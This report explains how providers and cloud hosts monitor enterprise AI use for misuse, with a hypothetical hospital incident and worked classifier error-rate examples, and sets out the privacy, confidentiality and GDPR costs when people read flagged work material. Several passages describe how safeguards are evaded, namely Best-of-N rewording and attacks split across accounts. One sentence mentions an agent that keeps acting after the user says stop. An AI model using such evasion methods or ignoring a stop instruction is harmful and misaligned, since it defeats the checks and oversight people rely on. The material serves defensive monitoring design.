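# Human review of flagged enterprise AI interactions: privacy and confidentiality costs

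## How confidential work material comes before a human reviewer

Human review of flagged AI interactions means that a person reads an exchange between a user and an AI model after an automated system has flagged it as possible misuse. The exchange includes the prompt, the model's response, and any documents, emails or tool results they contain. Companies that develop and run AI models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, review flagged interactions to catch people who use the models for fraud, cyberattacks or work on biological weapons. Some cloud companies that give organisations access to those models do the same. The automated and human checks together are usually called abuse monitoring. When the user is at work, a flagged interaction may also contain a client's secrets, details of a colleague's illness or a lawyer's advice, which the reviewer reads while looking for misuse.

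### The path of one request

In a hypothetical case, an intruder has broken into a hospital's network, and the hospital has hired an IT services firm to clean up. An engineer at the firm comes back from holiday and asks the firm's AI assistant to "summarise the thread with the hospital about last week's incident."

The engineer is the employee, and the firm is the customer, meaning the organisation that buys the assistant for its staff or builds it into a product. The provider is the company that develops and operates the model. The firm may get the model through a cloud host, such as Amazon Bedrock or Microsoft Foundry, which lets customers use another company's model. The emails also involve the hospital's IT manager, its lawyer, and a nurse whose account the intruder took over. The firm accepted the provider's or the host's terms of service, but these people have agreed to nothing, and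 the nurse does not know that the assistant exists.

The engineer typed ten words, but the prompt that reaches the model is much longer. Microsoft 365 Copilot, a workplace assistant, searches the emails, chats and documents that the user has permission to open, adds what it finds to the user's request, and sends the enlarged prompt to the model. Microsoft calls this grounding. Anthropic's assistant, Claude, can reach the same kind of material through a connector, which Anthropic describes as a secure proxy that fetches items from Outlook, SharePoint, OneDrive and Teams at the time of the request. These items enter the conversation as tool results. In the hospital case, the prompt might contain two dozen emails with their quoted replies, a server log containing the intruder's script, a network diagram from a shared folder, and the lawyer's message on whether the hospital must notify its patients.

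Both products search only what the user has permission to open. That is a sensible safeguard against snooping by colleagues, but it doesn't protect the nurse, because the engineer is allowed to open the thread. Administrators can narrow the search further. Google lets them stop Gemini, its assistant for Google Workspace, from searching Drive or Gmail, although Gemini can still read a Drive file that a user links in the prompt. Client-side encryption is stricter, because no Google system or employee can open the files it protects. An assistant may also pass part of a prompt to another company's tool, and OpenAI warns that such data then falls under that company's retention policy.

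When the summary appears on the engineer's screen, parts of the thread already exist in several places. Anthropic states that the original emails and files stay in the customer's tenant (its own partition of Microsoft's cloud) and that the connector does not cache file content. Later in the same guide, it states that it retains tool results in stored chats. Both statements are true, but a buyer who reads only the first will underestimate how much the chat has copied. The customer's Microsoft 365 audit log records who fetched what and when, and Anthropic keeps its own record of tool use.

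OpenAI distinguishes two kinds of stored data for developers who use its models through its programming interface, or API. Application state is the data a feature needs in order to work, such as conversation history. Abuse monitoring logs are for enforcement, and may contain prompts, responses and the results of automated classifiers. For several features, OpenAI keeps application state until the customer deletes it, while it normally keeps abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days.

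The intruder's script is the likely cause of a flag. For the OpenAI models it hosts, Microsoft runs classifiers that sort text into categories of harm and rate the severity of each hit. Another component scores patterns over time, based on how often harmful content appears, how serious it is, and whether the behaviour looks deliberate, as it does with repeated attempts to get round a model's safeguards (jailbreaks). Microsoft may then sample the flagged interactions for a second check, by default with an AI model. A Microsoft employee may step in when the model's confidence is too low in a complicated context, or when no automated reviewer is available. A single request containing some attack code might never reach an employee, but an engineer's requests plausibly would if they included the intruder's tools all week.

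A provider may also want to keep traffic that no classifier has flagged, so that it can search for patterns. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as Best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker rewords the same prompt hundreds of times until a version gets past the safeguards. Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has therefore required 30 days of storage for its most capable models, which it calls "covered models". The rule also applied to organisations that previously had zero data retention (ZDR), an agreement that the provider does not store prompts and responses after processing a request. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, by November eligible customers could have ZDR back for a limited time on the generally available covered models. For everyone else using those models, a thread like the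 hospital's is stored for 30 days even if no classifier flags it.

### Who may open the record

Who can review a flagged request depends on how the customer reaches the model. On Foundry, for the models that Microsoft hosts itself, authorised Microsoft employees can open a flagged request by its ID number, from a locked-down workstation, once a team manager has approved. For deployments in the European Economic Area, these employees are also located there. On Bedrock, the reviewers would work for Amazon's cloud company, AWS. According to the autumn 2026 text of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS stores all traffic to Anthropic's models Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, unless the customer has zero data retention (ZDR). AWS staff may review what classifiers flag, and AWS shares none of the stored material with the model's provider. When a customer buys directly from Anthropic,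 the reviewers are a small set of approved Anthropic staff. OpenAI's wording, as quoted by the policy tracker ConductAtlas, allows review by specialised third-party contractors as well as authorised employees.

These answers can go out of date. AWS wrote in an earlier version of the Bedrock page that its abuse detection was "fully automated, so there is no human review". A firm that copied this assurance into its contract with the hospital and then moved to a newer model may no longer be able to keep that promise.

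People inside the firm can also read employees' interactions with an AI assistant. Microsoft explains that Copilot logs each interaction for auditing and for eDiscovery, the gathering of electronic records for legal proceedings. Administrators can search the stored prompts and responses with Purview, Microsoft's compliance tool, according to the company's 2024 documentation. In this compliance review, the employer checks how its own people use the assistant, whereas in misuse review the provider or cloud host checks for breaches of its usage rules.

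People also read interactions to improve a product. Google's users can tick a box to send a prompt and its output with their feedback, and Microsoft has had a setting in Copilot for Security, its assistant for security teams, that lets its staff read captured data to build and validate a security model. This kind of review raises some of the same concerns, but a customer can decline it and keep the product. The subject here is misuse and compliance review, which an individual employee can seldom decline and the outsiders in the thread never can.

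### What a human reader adds

If the flag on the engineer's work stands, Microsoft emails the customer once it has confirmed that abusive behaviour has reached a threshold. It usually gives the customer a chance to explain or fix the problem, but may suspend access if the abuse is severe or keeps recurring. A wrong flag could be damaging for a firm dealing with an emergency at a hospital.

A person who reads the thread would quickly see that the script is somebody else's and that the firm is working for the victim. In another flagged thread, the same reader might notice that someone is using the engineer's account to request attack tools aimed at a company the firm has never worked for, which would suggest that the login was stolen. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the human contribution as "confirming real misuse and clearing false positives".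 Microsoft's reviewers likewise "confirm or correct" the automated finding, and the company cautions that detection may be less accurate without them. Neither company quantifies the benefit. The claim that human review helps is plausible, but it comes from companies describing their own systems, and the benefit in practice depends heavily on how many of the flags are false.

The facts that clear the engineer are also the confidential ones. The script looks like an attack on its own, and looks defensive only when read with the hospital's name, the account of the break-in and the lawyer's email. Showing reviewers less of the thread would expose less confidential information, but they would also clear fewer innocent people.

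Many customers accept that someone must read flagged interactions but object to that person working for the provider. Those that Anthropic consulted, especially in regulated industries, wanted their own staff to do the review, since their rules limit who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports, and they already have people with the training and clearance. Microsoft recognises that some customers may conclude they "don't have the right to permit" its staff to store and read their prompts. The IT firm could well be one of them, as most of the secrets in the thread belong to the hospital. The drawback of leaving review to the customer is that, if the misuse comes from inside the firm, the provider is relying on the firm to look for it honestly.

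### Privacy and confidentiality

Privacy and confidentiality are different, though people tend to use the words interchangeably. Privacy concerns the interests of the people whom the material describes. Confidentiality is a duty to keep something from others, owed to another party such as a client, patient, employer or business partner. A reviewer can harm one without harming the other, or harm both, as could happen in the hospital thread.

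Suppose a consulting firm's flagged conversation includes a hospital client's network diagram, which shows an unpatched server and names no one. The firm has promised the hospital in writing to keep such material secret. If an employee of the cloud host opens the diagram without the hospital's permission, the firm may have broken its promise, but nobody's privacy has suffered. In the same conversation, a consultant remarks that a named nurse has been posting about her divorce on a public page and was probably too distracted to spot a fraudulent email. The remark reveals no hospital secret, and the firm never promised the nurse anything, but it lets a stranger read about her divorce alongside her name and workplace.

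The hospital can release the firm from its promise about the diagram, but it cannot waive the nurse's privacy on her behalf. Blanking out names gives the nurse some protection, but a reviewer can still see that the server is unpatched.

Confidentiality can also fail within the customer's own organisation. Law firms and consultancies often keep teams apart because their clients compete or are suing each other. Google says Gemini avoids leaks between practices in the same organisation by showing a session only to the user who held it. That limit does not apply to an administrator who searches everyone's prompts for compliance purposes, so a legitimate check could carry one client's information across the barrier between teams.

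### Storage, scanning and reading

After the model answers, the conversation can be stored, scanned by software or read by a person. A stored copy can be stolen, obtained through a court order or exposed by a later change of policy. Scanning does not in itself show the text to anyone, but it can create a record about the user and trigger a suspension. A person who reads the conversation learns what it contains, and deleting the stored copy after 30 days does not undo that.

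Products combine these exposures in different ways. For Copilot features in its Dynamics 365 and Power Platform business software, Microsoft scans for abuse by "transient processing" and does not store the content or have anyone read it for that purpose. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a system in which software scans stored content that the customer controls, either on the customer's own infrastructure or under the customer's encryption keys. OpenAI's staff receive only a safety signal, a short message giving the category and severity of the suspected misuse, except that OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse for manual review. Foundry's default abuse monitoring can involve all three.

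A provider may interfere with the confidentiality of work material by storing and scanning it, even if its staff never read it. This is a limited analogy from *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, in which the European Court of Human Rights treated bulk interception of communications as a gradual process, with the interference with privacy growing as the process continues. UK Human Rights Blog's *UK’s Bulk interception of communications violated Articles 8 and 10* (2021) lists the stages as interception and initial storage, automated selection, examination by analysts, and then further storage and use of the results, including sharing. The British government had argued that meaningful interference began only once someone selected a message for examination. Information Law and Policy Centre's *Not So Grand* (2021) notes that the court no longer treated access to the data as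 "a separate and further interference". The ruling concerns intelligence agencies and doesn't settle any question about a company's contract with its AI supplier.

Providers most often assure customers that they do not train on customer data, but that assurance covers none of the three. OpenAI's table of API features lists "No" under training in every row, yet most rows also list 30 days of retention for abuse monitoring. Google promises business customers that, without permission, it will not train on their content or have people review it outside their organisation, but administrators can set Gemini conversations in Workspace apps to be kept for anywhere from 90 days to indefinitely. Anthropic defended the 30-day rule in the same announcement that repeated that it has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission. The IT firm could pass the no-training promise on to the hospital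 in good faith, and the lawyer's email might still be in storage that a reviewer can open.

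## Estimating how much innocent material reviewers will read

Whether a reviewer ever opens something like the lawyer's email depends mainly on how often the automated system flags innocent work. A customer can estimate this before signing a contract, using four rates:

- Prevalence is the share of all interactions that are real misuse.
- Recall is the share of real misuse that the system flags.
- The false-positive rate is the share of innocent interactions that the system flags.
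- Precision is the share of flagged interactions that are real misuse.

The first three determine the fourth:

precision = (prevalence × recall) ÷ [(prevalence × recall) + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate]

When misuse is rare, most flags can be wrong even if a classifier wrongly flags only one innocent interaction in a thousand, because that rate applies to a very large number of innocent interactions. People easily confuse this false-positive rate with precision, the share of flags that are correct, so a buyer who hears the rate from a vendor may wrongly conclude that 999 flags in a thousand are correct.

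### A worked example

In an illustrative example, a bank has 20,000 staff who each have 20 interactions with an AI assistant per working day. Over a month of 21 working days, that makes 8.4 million interactions. If one in a million is misuse, there are 8.4 cases a month, and a classifier with 90% recall flags about 7.6 of them. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it also flags about 8,400 innocent interactions, so only about one flagged interaction in 1,100 is misuse.

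The bank then adds a second automated check, which passes 2% of the innocent items and 95% of the real ones. About 168 innocent items and 7.2 real ones now reach a person. Precision rises from 0.09% to about 4%, but reviewers still read about 23 innocent items for every real one.

If each innocent item names ten people, reviewers will see 1,680 names a month, or about 20,000 a year. Without the second check, they would see 84,000 a month. Some people will appear more than once, so the number of individuals is smaller, but a prompt with a long email thread attached could easily name more than ten people.

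The result depends heavily on the false-positive rate. At 1%, reviewers would read 1,680 innocent items a month, containing 16,800 names. At 0.01%, they would read about 17 items. Prevalence matters much less for privacy. If misuse were ten times as common, reviewers would see about 72 real cases and precision would rise to 30%, but they would still read 168 innocent items. This helps because the bank is unlikely to know how much misuse it has. It can still estimate how much innocent material will be flagged by running the classifiers for a trial week and counting the flags, without anyone reading the flagged items. The estimate will be good as long as misuse is rare.

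The weakest assumption in the example is the 2%. The first check has already wrongly flagged every innocent interaction that reaches the second, so if both checks make the same mistakes, far more than 2% will get through. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared a probe, a small classifier that works from the model's internal activations, with classifiers built from separate language models. The errors of the probe and a language-model classifier overlapped less than those of two language-model classifiers, and combining the probe with a language-model classifier stopped more attacks. The same probably holds for false alarms, but the paper tested this on attempted jailbreaks.

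### Published error rates

Anthropic has published rates in roughly the range of the example, though it has measured them in different ways. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper on an early version of its misuse classifiers, reports a test on 5,000 random conversations from free and paying individual users of Claude. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. With a count this small, another sample of the same size could easily have given 12 or 27. The rate also covers whole conversations by individuals, who may use the assistant quite differently from a bank's staff.

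Cunningham and colleagues had a much larger sample. They ran a newer system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, as a shadow deployment, which recorded verdicts without acting on them. The first stage passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries. The second stage therefore upheld fewer than 1% of the cases it received, so the 2% in the bank example looks reasonable. The paper's three earlier designs refused between 0.036% and 0.073% of live traffic.

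At 0.05%, the bank would have 4,200 flags a month. That rate includes correct flags as well as false alarms, but correct flags add little to it when misuse is rare. A more serious limitation is that these classifiers cover only help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A bank's provider would probably also check for cyberattacks and fraud, and each additional classifier adds its own false alarms.

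Broader safeguards can trigger far more often. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the safeguards on Fable 5 triggered in under 5% of sessions on average at launch. They covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers). A session usually contains several interactions, so this figure is not comparable with the 0.05%. If every session had 20 interactions with equal and independent chances of a flag, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of interactions. But flags cluster in certain sessions, so the real figure could be quite different.

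OpenAI also checks in two steps. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes small, fast classifiers that pick out content in areas such as biology and self-harm, and a slower reasoning model that then applies the detailed policy. In OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, the company's internal reasoning model scored 52.2% on "multi-policy accuracy" in a moderation test, the highest of the six models compared. This score is not a false-positive rate and is weak evidence of how the model performs on live traffic, but it's a good reason to ask a provider how well its second check performs rather than assume that a slower model will remove nearly all the mistakes.

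Anthropic's rates cover requests that its classifiers blocked or would have blocked, and people may read only a small fraction of these. A customer therefore also needs to ask its provider how many flagged interactions a person opens.

### Legitimate work that looks like misuse

People whose ordinary work resembles an attack trigger a disproportionate share of false alarms. Suppose 100 of the bank's 20,000 staff work in its security team, and the classifier wrongly flags 5% of their interactions. This 0.5% of staff would generate 2,100 of the 8,400 innocent flags, or a quarter. Their prompts may also contain the bank's most sensitive technical information, such as which systems have unpatched flaws.

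Some of this flagging is deliberate. Anthropic intends Fable 5's classifiers to block penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) and the development of exploits. It acknowledges that security professionals do such work every day, and that the work differs from crime in who does it and who authorised it. It classes debugging, log analysis and incident response as benign, and regards blocks on them as probable false positives.

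By this standard, a flag on the engineer helping the hospital would be an error, but a flag on a penetration tester the bank hired would not, even though the tester is just as innocent and the reviewer would read just as much confidential material. A provider's false-positive rate can therefore understate how much innocent work its reviewers see, because the provider may count a flag as correct whenever it meant to catch that topic.

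Anthropic also catches some requests that it expects to be harmless, which it calls a safety margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In June, Amazon researchers found a way around the model's safeguards, and Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also led to more flags on harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

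The errors have since become less frequent. Anthropic sampled cybersecurity-related traffic and had a language model identify purely defensive sessions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that the new safeguards blocked significantly less of this work than Fable 5's, though more than Claude Opus 5's. This is decent evidence of improvement, but the language model's mistakes in identifying those sessions carry over into the result.

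Biology had the broadest safeguards. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that many would be harmless. DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude's Benchmark Problems* says that Vals AI, a company that tests models, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test made up of long tasks, Fable 5 refused about 35%. These tests contain far more science than a bank's correspondence, so the bank should not plan for 35%, though a drug company or a security firm might need to.

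Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update reduced biology-related fallbacks, in which a less capable model answers instead, by about 85% in the company's own tests. The company expected the improvement to show in clinical work and in everyday questions, such as those about lab results and symptoms. A false alarm on a lab result is especially bad for privacy if a person reviews it, because the interaction may contain a patient's diagnosis and nothing the reviewer needs to see. The safeguards still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic (2026) stated in a help page on billing that by September biology was among the categories with its lowest false-positive rates, but it did not give the rates.

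### Attacks spread over many interactions

A classifier that judges each interaction separately can be very accurate and still miss an attack. In Best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker keeps rewording a prompt until one version gets through. If the classifier stops 99% of the versions and the attacker tries 300, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, assuming the attempts are independent. Reviewers who read only the flagged interactions would never see the successful version, because the classifier did not flag it. A reviewer who looked at all of the account's activity that afternoon would notice 300 near-copies of the same request.

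A counter of blocked prompts per account would catch this crude attack without storing any text. It would be much less useful against someone who splits a task into harmless-looking parts. An intruder with stolen logins might ask on Monday for a list of the bank's internet-facing systems, on Thursday for help reading an access log, and a week later, from a colleague's account, for a notice about password resets. Bank staff routinely make requests like these. Anthropic argues that stolen credentials are difficult to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour, which requires some record of what is normal.

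AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, create a related problem. OpenAI gives the example of a system that keeps acting after the user tells it to stop. The later action may be proper in itself, so a check can recognise it as a failure only by comparing it with the earlier instruction.

The system can connect a request made on Thursday with one made on Monday only if it still has Monday's request in some form. Nobody knows on Monday which requests will matter later, so the system has to keep everyone's. This is a sound reason to store unflagged traffic, as Anthropic does under its 30-day rule, but it doesn't establish that 30 days is the right length or that the system needs the full text rather than something less revealing. Anthropic did not say in its announcements of the rule how many attacks the stored history has exposed.

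Cross-interaction detection can also increase how much a reviewer reads per flag, because a person may have to open most of 50 requests to decide whether they make up an attack. If the bank's system flagged ten innocent patterns a month with 50 interactions in each, reviewers could open up to 500 innocent interactions, about three times the 168 in the original example. However, Anthropic expects the retained data to help it identify and reduce false positives, and a week of context might clear the hospital's engineer before anybody reads the thread.

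### Choosing the settings

A classifier typically scores each interaction and flags those above a threshold. *Constitutional Classifiers* describes choosing thresholds by first limiting false positives. The classifiers could add no more than 0.5 percentage points to the false-positive rate on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The chosen thresholds caught the most jailbreaks within that limit and two looser limits on other test prompts. A customer and provider could do something similar for human review by agreeing how many innocent items people may read each month and setting the threshold to fit.

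The table shows results for the bank under several settings, again using invented rates. Where a setting includes the second check, it works as before. All figures are monthly averages.

| Setting | Innocent items read | Real cases read | Real cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 168 | 7.2 | 1.2 |
| No second check | 8,400 | 7.6 | 0.8 |
| Lower threshold (99% recall, 1% false positives) | 1,680 | 7.9 | 0.5 |
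| Higher threshold (70% recall, 0.01% false positives) | 17 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| People read a random half of what passes both checks | 84 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| People read 10,000 random interactions, with no classifier | 10,000 | 0.01 | 8.4 |

Under the original settings, people read 23 innocent items for each real case. Lowering the threshold adds about 1,500 innocent items and finds 0.7 more cases, or over 2,000 innocent items for each additional case. That might be worthwhile for biological weapons, where one missed case could be catastrophic, but it would be hard to justify for spam. The second check is a much better tradeoff, since it spares people from reading more than 8,200 innocent items a month and misses one real case every two or three months.

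Reading a random half of the flags halves the innocent material reviewers read, but it also misses half the misuse they would otherwise have seen. Reviewers can sample unflagged traffic at random to find out what the classifier misses, but this hardly works for rare misuse. The 10,000 random interactions in the table have about a 1% chance of including even one real case. If all 10,000 turned out to be innocent, reviewers could conclude with 95% confidence only that misuse was below about 300 per million, which is 300 times the rate in the example.

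Planted attacks test recall better than random sampling does. Cunningham and colleagues had people try to attack the final system about 198,000 times over some 1,700 hours, and found one serious weakness. Such tests expose no customer's secrets, though real attackers may think of methods that the testers did not. Random sampling is more useful for measuring precision, because a reviewer who reads 50 flagged items will know whether most of them are innocent.

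The length of the stored history, or window, determines which parts of an attack the system can connect. With a seven-day window, the bank would hold about 2 million interactions, and the system could not link two requests made ten days apart. With a 30-day window it could link them, but the bank would hold about 8.4 million interactions. An attacker who spaced requests more than 30 days apart would evade both. A longer window doesn't necessarily make reviewers read more, but it keeps more confidential material in storage and gives them more to open once the system flags a pattern.

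## Data-protection duties when a person reads flagged material

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), reading a flagged interaction counts as processing any personal data in it, as does storing or scanning it. Personal data is information relating to a living person who has been or could be identified. The remark about the nurse's divorce is personal data, but the hospital's network diagram probably isn't, because it describes a server. An EU bank with 8.4 million stored interactions would have duties for nearly all of them, since each one at least records what a member of staff asked, and those duties become harder to meet once a person reads the text.

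### Who is responsible for the review

The GDPR distinguishes controllers, who decide why and how to process personal data, from processors, who process it on a controller's behalf. A controller has to justify the processing, tell people about it and respond when they exercise their rights. A processor mainly has to follow the controller's documented instructions and keep the data secure. When bank staff use an assistant to draft letters, the bank is the controller and the provider is its processor.

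It is harder to tell whether a provider reviews for misuse on the customer's behalf, and the providers' contracts only partly help. OpenAI's *Data processing addendum* (2024), which is no longer in force, listed "platform abuse, trust and safety monitoring" among the things the company did on the customer's behalf. OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025), in effect since January 1, 2026, drops those words and describes the company as a processor that handles customer data only "for the purposes of delivering the Services". Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) also makes the provider a processor, and its list of tasks includes "verifying or maintaining the quality, security, and integrity of the Services". That could cover misuse review, but a customer would have to ask Anthropic to be sure.

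There is a good argument that a provider reviewing content to enforce its own rules is acting for itself. The provider writes the usage policy, sets the classifier's threshold, chooses the reviewers and decides whether to suspend the account. OpenAI tells developers that it needs abuse monitoring logs "to enforce our Usage Policies", and customers need its approval to keep their content out of those logs. Anthropic's addendum is even clearer evidence, because it allows Anthropic to keep customer data after a contract ends if this is "necessary to combat harmful use of the Services". The GDPR requires a processor to delete or return the data at that point unless EU or national law requires it to keep a copy. There is no exception for fighting misuse, so it is difficult to see how Anthropic could be keeping the data as a processor.

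The customer also benefits from the review. If an intruder has stolen a bank employee's login, the bank wants someone to notice, and the GDPR requires processors to help keep data secure. A bank that signs up knowing about the monitoring has arguably instructed the provider to do it. This argument works well for stolen logins but less well when the provider checks whether the bank's own staff are asking about weapons, because the provider would do that even if the bank objected.

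Under Article 28, a processor that decides the purposes and means of processing counts as a controller for that processing, whatever the contract calls it. On the most convincing reading, the provider is a processor when it answers the prompt and a controller when it reviews the prompt under its own policy. If so, the provider needs its own legal justification for the review, and the bank needs one for passing the data on. If the provider is a processor throughout, the bank is answerable for the review and must be able to show that it instructed the provider to carry it out. A customer should ask the provider to state its role in writing.

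The hospital is the controller of its emails and the IT firm helping it is the processor. The AI provider is therefore a sub-processor, and the firm needs the hospital's authorisation before using the provider. OpenAI includes contract terms for customers who are themselves processors. Anthropic includes them for international transfers, but its addendum otherwise describes the customer as the controller, which would be wrong for this firm.

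### Legal basis and purpose

Under the GDPR, a controller needs one of six legal bases to process personal data, and most of them are poorly suited to misuse review. Consent is weak because employees can seldom refuse their employer freely, and outsiders whose data appears in the material have not been asked. The contract basis requires a contract with the person concerned, and an employee usually has none with the AI provider. A legal obligation must come from EU or member-state law. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that US law requires OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse material, but a US duty would not be enough by itself.

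The remaining legal basis is legitimate interests. The controller must have a genuine interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and the interests of the people whose data is in the material must not outweigh it. The first condition is easy to meet, since the GDPR's recitals give fraud prevention and network security as examples of legitimate interests.

Necessity is harder to show, and it depends on the error rates. In the bank example, a provider that skipped the second automated check would struggle to justify having people read thousands more innocent items. The balance also depends on what the reviewer is looking for, since ruling out a biological weapon can justify reading a stranger's emails but ruling out spam cannot.

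Under the separate test of purpose limitation, a company that has collected data for one purpose may not use it for an incompatible one. The hospital gathered its emails to deal with a break-in, so a provider that reads them to check for misuse of its model is using them for a new purpose. Whether the two purposes are compatible depends on how closely they are connected, what the people concerned would expect, how sensitive the data is, how the new use could affect those people, and what safeguards apply. Checking incident-response emails for hacking seems fairly close to the original purpose, but checking sick notes for weapons research is far from the reason they were collected.

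The same rule limits how the material can be used after the review. If a reviewer clears a thread but notices that an employee is looking for another job, the reviewer should not tell the employer. Using the cleared thread to train a better classifier would be a separate purpose and would need its own justification.

### Health data and other sensitive details

The GDPR gives extra protection to "special categories" of data, including health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, trade-union membership and sexual orientation. To process such data, a controller needs an exception from a closed list in addition to a legal basis such as legitimate interest. The exceptions include explicit consent, duties under employment law, legal claims, and a substantial public interest that EU or national law recognises. There is no general exception for a private company looking for misuse of its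 product.

Providers' standard contracts assume that special categories of personal data, such as health data, will rarely appear. Anthropic's contract lists "None" under this heading. OpenAI states that it does not intend to receive sensitive data "unless the user includes it unexpectedly in unstructured data". However, health data is to be expected in a human-resources (HR) department's prompts. A customer who plans to use an assistant for HR work should have the contract's schedule corrected to reflect that use.

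A provider cannot tell which flagged items contain health data without scanning them, and a reviewer may already have opened one by then. This is probably the most serious legal weakness of human review in Europe. One solution is to scan flagged items automatically before review and send any that contain sensitive details elsewhere, for example to the customer's own staff. A flag can also create sensitive data. For example, a note that a named employee may have attempted a cyberattack could fall under the GDPR's separate restrictions on data about criminal offences.

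### How much, how long and who

Data minimisation means using no more personal data than the purpose requires. A reviewer could start with the passage that triggered the flag and open the rest of the thread only if the passage is unclear. Reviewing an attack spread over 50 interactions would require reading more, but the reviewer should be able to explain why the extra material was needed.

The GDPR sets no fixed storage period, but it requires the controller to justify the period it chooses. Thirty days is easier to justify for flagged material than for everyone's ordinary traffic. The exceptions to the 30-day limit matter more than its length. Anthropic may keep content longer if its automated systems have flagged it, so content flagged by mistake can be stored longer than other innocent material. OpenAI may exceed 30 days where this is "reasonably necessary to protect our services or any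 third party from harm". A customer should therefore ask how soon the provider deletes an item after a reviewer clears it.

Article 28 requires a processor to bind its staff to confidentiality, and Article 32 requires security that fits the risk. Both providers promise confidentiality in their addenda. Anthropic also says it gives staff only the access their jobs need, logs what they do and trains them every year. These sensible measures make review safer, but a person still reads the material, and confidentiality doesn't provide a legal basis for that.

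A reviewer who opens a celebrity's thread out of curiosity has caused a personal data breach, even if the data goes no further. The bank would have 72 hours from becoming aware of the breach to notify its regulator, unless the breach was unlikely to put anyone at risk. Anthropic promises to tell customers of a breach within 48 hours of becoming aware of it, and OpenAI promises to tell them "without undue delay".

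### Assessing the risk and telling people

A controller must carry out a data protection impact assessment before starting any processing likely to put people at high risk. The GDPR gives large-scale use of special-category data as an example, and a programme that scans every employee's prompts and lets people read some of them would very likely qualify. In the assessment, the controller describes the processing, tests whether it is necessary and proportionate, identifies the risks and sets out how to reduce them. If a high risk remains, the controller must consult its regulator before going ahead. In their addenda, both providers promise reasonable help with assessments. The bank should use that help to get actual figures, such as how many flagged items people read and how many of those turn out to be innocent.

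People also have a right to know who receives their data. The bank can tell its staff in a privacy notice. Informing outsiders is harder, because the bank often gets their details from somebody else's email. It normally has up to a month to inform them, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Writing to everyone mentioned in 8.4 million interactions would clearly be disproportionate, but the bank would then need to protect them in other ways, such as by publishing the information.

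OpenAI makes the customer responsible for notifying people, and the customer guarantees that it has given "all necessary notices". If a hospital's notice mentions only "IT suppliers", a nurse would learn very little from it about a stranger reading her remark about her divorce. If the provider is a controller for the review, it has its own duty to inform her, but it knows even less about how to reach her than a customer such as a hospital or bank does.

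### Reviewers in other countries

Even if a European customer's data is stored in the EU, regulators treat making it visible to a separate company outside the European Economic Area, including another company in the provider's group, as an international transfer. The transfer needs either an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that a country protects data well enough, or another safeguard such as the Commission's standard contractual clauses. An exporter using the clauses must also check whether the other country's laws would undermine them.

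According to OpenAI's *Sub-processor list* (2026), OpenAI may share samples of flagged content with outside companies that help review it, including TaskUs, which processes the data in the Philippines, and Accenture, which does so in the United States, Canada and the Philippines. Cinder, a US company, supplies the review platform and keeps the samples only during the review. This applies to content from the API and ChatGPT Business. For ChatGPT Enterprise, the list mentions moderation only of GPTs, the custom versions of ChatGPT that users build, so the choice of product affects who might read a conversation.

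The Philippines has no adequacy decision, so a transfer there would normally rely on the standard clauses. OpenAI commits to using these clauses or an adequacy decision for European data. That may make the transfer lawful, but the nurse would probably still be surprised to learn where her emails went. Customers can object to a new sub-processor within 30 days of notice at OpenAI and 15 days at Anthropic, though objecting doesn't guarantee that the provider will change its plans.

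OpenAI also offers European data residency, which governs where its infrastructure stores and processes customer content. It requires one of four abuse-monitoring arrangements. Three of them largely keep content away from human reviewers, but under the fourth, Safety Retention, OpenAI may still have people review what its classifiers flag. A European customer with this arrangement needs to ask where the reviewers work as well as where the servers are. Microsoft addresses reviewer location more directly by committing to use reviewers in the European Economic Area for deployments there.

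### The SRB ruling and masked transcripts

In most cases, many of these duties still apply if a provider masks names before a reviewer sees the transcript, although under a recent ruling masking may sometimes remove them.

The case began with the failure of a Spanish bank, Banco Popular, in 2017 (Court of Justice of the EU, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept*, 2025). The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should get compensation. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form, which meant that they could be linked to their authors only with separate information. Several people complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their data. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions,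 agreed with them. A lower court annulled the EDPS's decision, but the Court of Justice overturned that judgment on September 4, 2025 and sent the case back.

The Court made three findings:

- A personal opinion relates to the person who expressed it, so the EDPS did not need to examine the content, purpose or effect of each comment to establish this.
- Pseudonymised data is not always personal data for everyone. If the recipient cannot realistically identify the people, it may not be personal data for that recipient.
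- The duty to tell people about recipients depends on whether the data was personal for the controller when it collected it. It does not matter whether the recipient could identify anyone.

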